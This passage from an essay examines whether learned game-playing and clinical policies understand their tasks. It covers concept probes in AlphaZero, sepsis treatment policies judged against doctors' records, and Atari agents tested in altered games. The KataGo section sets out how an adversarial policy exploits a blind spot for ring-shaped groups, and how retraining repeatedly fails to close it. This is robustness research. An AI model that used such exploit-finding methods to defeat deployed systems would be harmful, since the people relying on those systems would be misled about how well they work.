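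Silver and colleagues report building in only the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. The program could play any legal move, including a kind that was excluded as foolish in all earlier programs, and it was rewarded only for winning.

Knowing the rules was a large advantage, however. The search uses them to work out what position follows each move, which is like giving a reactor controller a perfect simulator of its plant. AlphaGo Zero therefore had to learn which positions are good, but not how a move changes the board. It still relied heavily on search. In a later, larger version, the network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

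### Corner sequences and ladders

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues show five human joseki that AlphaGo Zero found and when each first appeared in its games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a summary for the public, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the program accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days.

A joseki's first appearance in training is weak evidence, because a few of the many known joseki would probably turn up by chance. A program that chose at random among ten sensible moves at each turn would play any particular eight-move sequence about once in 100 million attempts, and training included about 20 million corners.

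The program's eventual preference for some of these sequences is more informative. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals also play this sequence often. AlphaGo Zero cannot have copied it from them, and neither its reward nor its set of moves favored the corners. The most likely common cause is the game itself, in which the same moves work well for any player. This argument from shared constraints is stronger here than for the reactor controllers, because AlphaGo Zero's design leaves far fewer other explanations.

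The program later dropped this version of the invasion for a variation that was new to human players, so its agreement with professionals on that corner fell as its play improved. Silver and colleagues also found that closer agreement with humans did not mean stronger play. They trained a second network, with the same design, to predict the moves of strong human players. It matched human moves more often than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

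AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, blocking it each time it extends. The group is captured if it runs into the edge, but escapes if it first reaches a friendly stone. Ladders are among the first things beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than other basic ideas, which surprised Silver and colleagues. It may have learned them late because a ladder can run for dozens of moves, further than a poorly guided search usually reaches.

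People judge each other's knowledge from samples. A Go player who uses professional corner sequences has almost certainly understood ladders for years, so a teacher who sees those sequences doesn't need to check. The same inference could be wrong for a self-taught program, because it doesn't have to learn the easy things first.

### Reading chess concepts from a network

DeepMind then generalised the method to create AlphaZero, which learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Chess is convenient for studying what such a program has learned because programmers have already written many human chess concepts as formulas for conventional chess engines.

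McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these concepts inside the network. They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position, such as 1 if the player is in check and 0 otherwise, or a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from the chess engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves.

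For each concept, they trained a probe, which is a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept from the network's internal activity. They showed the network up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity z at one layer, which consists of 16,384 numbers. They then fitted a weighted sum,

g = w · z + b,

to come as close as possible to c, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights in w at zero. (For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the sum into a probability.) Finally, they tested the probe on positions that it had not seen. They did this for every layer and for many stages of training.

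The position on the board determines the value of every concept, so a sufficiently complicated probe could score highly by working out the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept the probes simple and compared their scores with those of probes that used the raw board or an untrained network. If the trained network's activity gives a higher score, training has made the concept easier to read.

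The probes found many of the concepts in the network. Their scores were typically low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. The probes detected whether the player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or faced checkmate on the next move. They also recovered much of Stockfish's overall score for a position. They failed on some other concepts, many of them involving pawns.

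McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the numbers of pieces alone. After about 128,000 training steps, the weight for each piece settled near the value that chess books give. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth and that the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between them.

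Particular moves were less consistent than concepts. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times, with different random starting values, and looked at Black's reply in the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Experts now consider the two replies about equally good, but for many years they thought the Berlin slightly worse. In those years, whether a single trained network matched expert opinion would have depended on its random starting values. Similarly, a reactor agent might settle on either of two adequate valves.

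### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can sometimes read a concept from a network's layers even though the concept doesn't affect the network's choices. In AlphaZero, a probe can read Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from early layers but not from the last shared layer. The measure also barely improves predictions of the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues conclude that it probably plays no direct part in how AlphaZero judges positions.

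In a longer preprint, also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also note that a probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. Researchers could test this by changing only the concept and seeing whether the network's choice changes, but changing one chess concept often changes others. If a queen shields its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could instead alter the network's internal activity, but this might create a state that never occurs in normal play and lead to meaningless output. McGrath and colleagues made neither kind of change, and they describe their results as correlations.

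Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used probes and behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. They chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect through the other. They built boards on which the program would win if it used a given concept correctly and lose if it did not.

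In tests at the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help a player connect stones. With search, the program passed these tests earlier in training than the network did alone, which suggests that the program first found the moves by calculation and the network then learned them. But in every such test the opponent was about to cut a winning chain, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass by following a more general rule of preventing such cuts. This is a milder form of the forced-choice problem, because the program still has to pick the right cell from many. They also didn't check whether the program played badly on the boards where their probes failed to find the concept.

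### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that human players lack. They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares the line of play it chooses with inferior lines. They recorded the network's activity z⁺ along the best line and z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

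v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a vector represents something that the best line has more of. A reversed inequality finds things that the best line avoids.

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each vector, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

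In one example, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of nine points against six. White would be losing after this trade if the pawn's advance had not weakened Black's king.

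Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the test. Each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

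Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the gains and losses imply an error of about 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would still be nearly three times the error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They had compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but only for the earlier version of AlphaZero. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have shown whether they learned the particular concepts.

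The study also reverses the usual test of agreement, since a grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Before studying, some of the best players in the world agreed with the program on a quarter of the puzzles. The researchers had selected positions likely to produce disagreement, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary games, but low agreement in these positions did not indicate that AlphaZero lacked chess knowledge.

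### A group that Go programs misjudge

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a large gap in what such programs learn. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, also learns by self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

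The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large group in a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture, too late to save the group.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human player. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

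Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then used it without help from a computer and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win.

Other players have used the ring attack to beat several strong Go programs besides KataGo, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. This weakens the argument from independent discovery, because separately trained programs learned the same mistake. Similar learners may converge because of the game itself or because of a shared weakness in how they learn. Agreement between a program and people is better evidence about the game, because people learn very differently from programs and, in this case, do not share the mistake.

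Ordinary games did not reveal the flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before them. No number of games without a large ring can show whether a program has the flaw.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that network with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

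*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further attacks on KataGo. By then KataGo had trained on many more positions, including some from the team's own attacks, but a new adversary that used a larger, oblong ring won 56% of games against a May 2024 network examining 65,536 positions per move. The team also found an unrelated flaw in a slightly older network, which would needlessly give away two stones and thereby revive one of the attacker's dead groups.

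They next tried nine rounds of training KataGo against each new adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few % of games to the attacks it had practised against. However, a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defence, found another kind of ring and won 81% of games against this KataGo at 512 positions per move. To human players, the variations are subtle and about equally easy to defend against.

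Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. They trained a Go program of professional strength with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that tries to build and capture a ring, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in all its own games. Self-play keeps a program from copying people, but also from learning about dangers that only a different kind of player would create.

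The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the results do not show whether networks from 2025 or 2026 have the same weakness.

### How much one blind spot matters

A defender of KataGo could say that the comparison with people is unfair. Go is too complex for perfect play, so every player has weaknesses, and the original adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training to find this one. Nobody can practise against a fixed copy of a human professional for millions of games. If someone could, they might find blind spots in professionals too.

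KataGo judges almost all groups better than any person does, and it learned to do so without copying anyone, which is a good reason not to conclude that it knows nothing about capturing stones. But the failed attempts to fix its mistake with ring-shaped groups are harder to reconcile with such knowledge than the mistake itself. A person who loses one ring and hears why will watch for rings of every size. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle those, but it remained vulnerable to new variations. That is what one would expect if it was learning particular patterns, and it is unlikely for a player who understands that an attacker can surround and capture a ring like any other group.

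Knowledge of this kind can be real and still fail in situations that ordinary play never reaches, as the rule about the pressuriser did at Three Mile Island. Reactor controllers have an advantage over Go programs because a Go opponent can deliberately steer the game towards a program's weakest point, and a reactor cannot. A controller could therefore have a serious flaw for years without any consequence. A fault can still produce a state that exposes the flaw by accident, as the stuck valve did. Developers could look for such states in advance by training an adversary to choose faults and starting conditions in a simulated plant, though it would find only states that the simulator can produce.

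## A sepsis treatment policy judged by its agreement with doctors

In a game or a simulated reactor, researchers can see what happens when a learned policy does something no expert would do. Intensive-care researchers have no comparable patient simulator and cannot let an untested policy treat people, so they usually evaluate it on records of how doctors treated past patients. Those records show a treatment's outcome only where a doctor chose it, so researchers can score a policy only if it sometimes agrees with the doctors.

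### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is a 2018 study of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often give fluids through a vein, along with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on hospital records to look for better doses.

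The researchers developed their policy, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a teaching hospital in Boston, using 80% of them for training. For each admission they took up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group was one possible patient state. An action was a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. Each dose had five levels, zero and four ranges that each covered a quarter of the non-zero doses, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards.

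The researchers then counted how often each action in each state led to each of the other states, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. An algorithm used these counts as a crude simulation of a hospital to work out the best action for every state. Leaving out the rare transitions meant that the policy could recommend only treatments that doctors had given fairly often to similar patients.

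Komorowski and colleagues repeated this 500 times with different groupings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals and estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

They also reported that doctors gave almost exactly the policy's recommended dose of vasopressor 58% of the time, and of fluids 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and rose as doses went further above or below them.

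Most of the 58% agreement is agreement to give no vasopressors. Patients were off vasopressors 83% of the time, and the policy would have withheld them 70% of the time, so the doctors and the policy must have agreed on withholding them at least 53% of the time. Two unrelated policies with these rates would both withhold them 0.83 × 0.70, or 58%, of the time.

### Why patients with matching doses did better

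Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die whatever the treatment. A policy that recommends small doses for most patients will therefore agree with doctors on the healthier patients and disagree on the sicker ones. Mortality will then be lowest among patients whose dose matched the policy's recommendation, even if the policy's advice is useless.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had demonstrated this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), some months before the AI Clinician was published. They trained a policy on sepsis patients from the same Boston database and plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They then drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random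 and for one that never treated anyone. The curves were similar, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

For the policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received, so the curve only shows that patients on high doses die more often. The other curves look similar because most non-zero doses are small and a few are very large. The typical dose in three of the four ranges is therefore close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the gap is almost equal to the dose received unless a policy recommends the top range.

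The AI Clinician's plot had another weakness, which its developers later pointed out. It averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses over each patient's whole stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 came from importance sampling, which reweights old records to resemble those that the new policy would have produced. Each patient n gets a weight

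w_n = Π π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

where the product runs over the patient's treatment decisions. Here π_e is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action a_t in state s_t, and π_b is the probability that doctors would. If R_n is the patient's reward, the policy's estimated value is the weighted average

V = Σ w_n R_n / Σ w_n.

The AI Clinician's version applies the weights step by step, but the principle is the same. If the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the doctors makes a patient's weight zero and removes that patient from the estimate. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the 24 alternatives. Every patient then counts, but if doctors were equally likely to take either action, one mismatch still makes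 the weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

Suppose 1,000 patients each go through three decisions, and at each decision doctors treat 20% of them at random. A new policy would treat 99% of the time. Each treatment multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.20, or 4.95, and each decision not to treat multiplies it by 0.01/0.80, or 0.0125.

| Times treated | Expected number of patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
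|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 121 | 97% |
| 2 | 96 | 0.31 | 3% |
| 1 | 384 | 0.0008 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 512 | 0.000002 | Almost none |

Eight patients carry 97% of the weight. If 80% of all the patients survive, the doctors score 60. The new policy then looks better than the doctors if seven of the eight survive, with a score of about 75, but worse if only six survive, with a score of about 50.

Real patients go through more decisions, and the policy can disagree with the doctors at each one. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their learned policy on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

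A larger database would reduce the noise but not remove bias. The weights are correct only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and the outcome. Suppose one state groups together 80 mild patients, of whom 4 die, and 20 severe patients, of whom 10 die. Doctors can see the difference and treat only the severe patients. If researchers estimate the value of never treating anyone, their estimate uses only the mild patients, and the predicted mortality is 5%, compared with 14% under the doctors. But every severe patient might die without treatment, which would bring mortality to 24%.

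Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy in one of their weighted estimates. Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options that doctors had hardly ever tried.

The learned recommendations were also unstable. In a version with 100 patient states, repeating the clustering from different random starts produced policies that chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. A policy's agreement with doctors could therefore depend partly on the clustering's random start.

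### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance sampling doesn't test policies on the hard cases. If doctors do everything right and the patient still dies, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that recommended something else.

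The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate used only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. If it had, they argued, it would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician was not simply a no-drug policy, but its score could still have been biased, because the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice may have been unusual in other ways. The developers accepted that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ.

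Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The AI Clinician's developers objected that this was a single example from a different model, trained on different patients. They added that the patient's real doctors had tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The objection is fair, and the example is better evidence about what such training can produce than about the AI Clinician itself.

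The criticism of the four-hour steps applies more directly. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single step. The summary for that step may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. The developers conceded that four hours was coarse and described it as a compromise with the available data.

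They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action, and they offered this as evidence that the policy avoided rare treatments. But doctors would still very rarely match the policy at every step. If doctors matched it half the time, independently at each step, they would match it throughout for only one in 16,384 patients with 14 steps, which is about the average in the data.

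In the other check, the table of transitions predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. However, the simulated patients were treated under the doctors' policy, so the table could reproduce the results of ordinary care and still be wrong about treatments that doctors seldom gave.

The developers stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and that it needed prospective testing. A later trial, ARISE FLUIDS, tested something close to its average advice. *To squeeze or not to squeeze*, from St Emlyn's, describes how emergency departments randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, to either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Doctors who reviewed the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that 90-day mortality did not differ between the groups.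 This result does not support the idea that the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice saves lives, though the trial did not test the system itself, which adjusts doses to each patient.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, addressed a narrower problem. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may then add a second one, vasopressin. Guidelines give little help with the timing. Each hour, the learned policy decided only whether to start vasopressin.

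The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The reward combined survival with short-term measures, including blood pressure and a score for organ failure. This addresses one objection to the AI Clinician, whose reward depended only on survival.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
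| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling. The odds of death in hospital were also 19% lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Both results rely on agreement between the doctors and the rule. An hour counted as a match if the doctors did what the rule recommended, even if that was not starting the drug.

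The rule and the doctors usually disagreed on the hour to start vasopressin. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour. Since a patient can start the drug only once, most of the hours counted as agreement were probably hours in which starting it was neither recommended nor done.

OVISS has better safeguards than the AI Clinician's mortality plot. Mortality was higher when treatment matched any of three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds a threshold, so agreement with a rule was not enough by itself to predict lower mortality. Starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock was not associated with mortality, which makes it less likely that the OVISS result merely reflects early treatment.

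However, the association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or reduced the weight given to future rewards. The data also did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. According to Kalimouttou and colleagues, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both mortality and the chance of following the rule by a little over 45%.

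Other clinicians have been cautious. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, judges the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Part of the difference arises because OVISS reports an odds ratio, which is further from 1 than the corresponding risk ratio when deaths are common. The trials also mainly tested whether to give these drugs, rather than when to start them. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at such decisions. The review *Transforming sepsis management* overstates the strength of the evidence by wrongly describing OVISS as a prospective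 study.

### Trials and protocols since OVISS

A randomised trial can test early vasopressin without relying on cases where doctors happened to agree with a policy. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes such a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

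According to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City found that giving a drug for septic shock earlier did not improve survival. The location and the research question suggest that this is the VASSPR result. If so, it is evidence against a large average benefit from starting early. It does not refute the OVISS rule, which also depends on lactate, organ failure and the time since the onset of shock. Doctors in VASSPR could also depart from their hospital's strategy, which would make any real difference between the strategies harder to detect.

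Mortality has also been lower when doctors followed a different rule. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. The difference remained after adjustment for several measures of severity, though de Nadal warns that it may not be causal.

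By the published percentages, about 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never received vasopressin, because they never reached the threshold. Doctors could follow the protocol for these patients by not giving the drug. They were probably less ill to begin with, so lower mortality among patients whose care matched a rule cannot by itself show which rule is better. The result does not contradict OVISS, however, since in about two-thirds of the departures from the protocol, doctors did not give vasopressin to patients on high doses of norepinephrine.

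### Agreement as a condition of measurement

The AI Clinician's evaluation relied on agreement with doctors at several points. The researchers restricted the policy to treatments that doctors often gave. They scored it mainly on patients whose actual treatment matched its recommendations, and chose among 500 candidate policies by a confidence limit that tends to favour policies with more such patients. Finally, they reported lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's as further support.

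Gottesman and colleagues have good reason to recommend keeping learned policies close to doctors' practice, since records contain no evidence about the effects of treatments that nobody tried. But if researchers count only the cases where the policy agrees with doctors, they learn nothing from finding agreement in those cases (its likelihood ratio is 1). The outcomes in those cases can still be informative if there are enough patients and the records include doctors' reasons for their treatment choices.

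Recent work still uses both kinds of measure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses weighted importance sampling to evaluate a policy on the records of 6,928 patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports agreement with clinicians separately from the policy's quality and safety. Reporting agreement is useful if it shows readers how much of the policy can be tested with the records. High agreement means the evaluation covers more of the policy's decisions, but it doesn't make the untested decisions safer.

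The same problem would arise if engineers evaluated a reactor controller on plant logs. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the water injection at the decisive moment. A controller that kept injecting water would have disagreed with them, so importance sampling would have given that record almost no weight. The controller's score would have come from ordinary days, and a controller that also cut the injection would have scored nearly the same.

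## Atari players and orbit predictors in altered worlds

Researchers can run tests in altered versions of a video game or simulated solar system, which hospital records don't allow. They can change a cue that a shallow policy might depend on while keeping the important rules the same.

### A human trick in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, a player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks at the top. Skilled players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many bricks. A program that DeepMind described in 2015 learned to do the same, and it became one of the best-known examples of a learned policy that seems to use a human strategy.

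Tunnelling alone is weak evidence of a plan, because any player who keeps the ball in play will eventually open a gap and the ball will go through it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the more specific claim that an agent aims at the tunnel. They trained a Breakout agent and made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. The maps highlighted the gap in the bricks, as one would expect if the agent were aiming at it. But a general habit of aiming at gaps does not explain what happened when they shifted the bricks sideways. The highlighting weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

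The same study shows, however, that an agent's behaviour can change while the highlighting stays nearly the same. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. When the researchers replaced the displayed score with random numbers, or kept resetting it to zero, the agent earned fewer points, usually because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent may have used the score as a clock that indicated which memorised move came next, whereas an expert would ignore the score when choosing where to go.

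Such checks were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps, only three of which had more direct experimental support.

### New layouts with the same rules

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, had already tested play in altered versions of Breakout. They compared two kinds of learner. A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned a policy directly. Their own system, the Schema Network, learned short rules of cause and effect, each of which lists some conditions and predicts one change or reward at the next moment. It searched for rules that made

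share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions

as small as possible, where C sets the price of complexity. To play, it worked backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

The researchers then changed the layout and gave neither system further training.

| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
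| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on the standard game, so its score did not drop when the paddle moved. Kansky and colleagues give no standard score for A3C, so we cannot tell how far its score fell. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies use, and may have played poorly even before the paddle moved.

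Their last test is more convincing because both systems had trained until they stopped improving. Six colours of brick earned a point and two lost one, and during training the colours appeared in random places. For the test, the researchers put the good bricks in one half of the wall and the bad ones in the other. A player who knows that colour determines the reward should aim for the good half. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged 1.6 with information about objects and −3.8 without it.

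The Schema Network received a list of objects and their parts, which made its task easier, as did the game's lack of randomness. Still, its performance shows that a program can learn enough from one version of Breakout to play others.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions people can read as a series of comparisons between objects. In Pong, where two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, one successful agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

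The agent could play this way because the computer-controlled opponent constantly follows the ball, keeping its paddle at almost the same height. The correlation between the two heights is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

In the ordinary game, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks the same as one that follows the ball, as an expert would. Saliency maps of conventional neural-network agents also looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, and both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. When they trained one of their readable agents without any information about the opponent, it could play with the opponent visible or hidden, so the ball provides enough information to play.

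Agents might also fail against an invisible opponent simply because they had never seen such a picture. A gentler change keeps the opponent visible but freezes it whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried this on several standard agents. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent that used a deep Q-network (DQN) fell from 19 to −15, and one trained with PPO, another common method, fell from 18 to −15. An agent trained with a third method, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so agents do not always learn to depend on the opponent's paddle.

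### Making the games easier

The frozen opponent was one of more than 200 changes that Blüml and colleagues made to Atari games by editing the console's memory as the games ran. A drop in score may only mean that a game has become harder, so they mostly chose changes that should make the game easier or leave it about as hard.

They tested six standard agents, and several others that receive information about objects, on 17 games. Most had trained for 200 million frames, or about 900 hours of play at normal speed. For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. Each person practised the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

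| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
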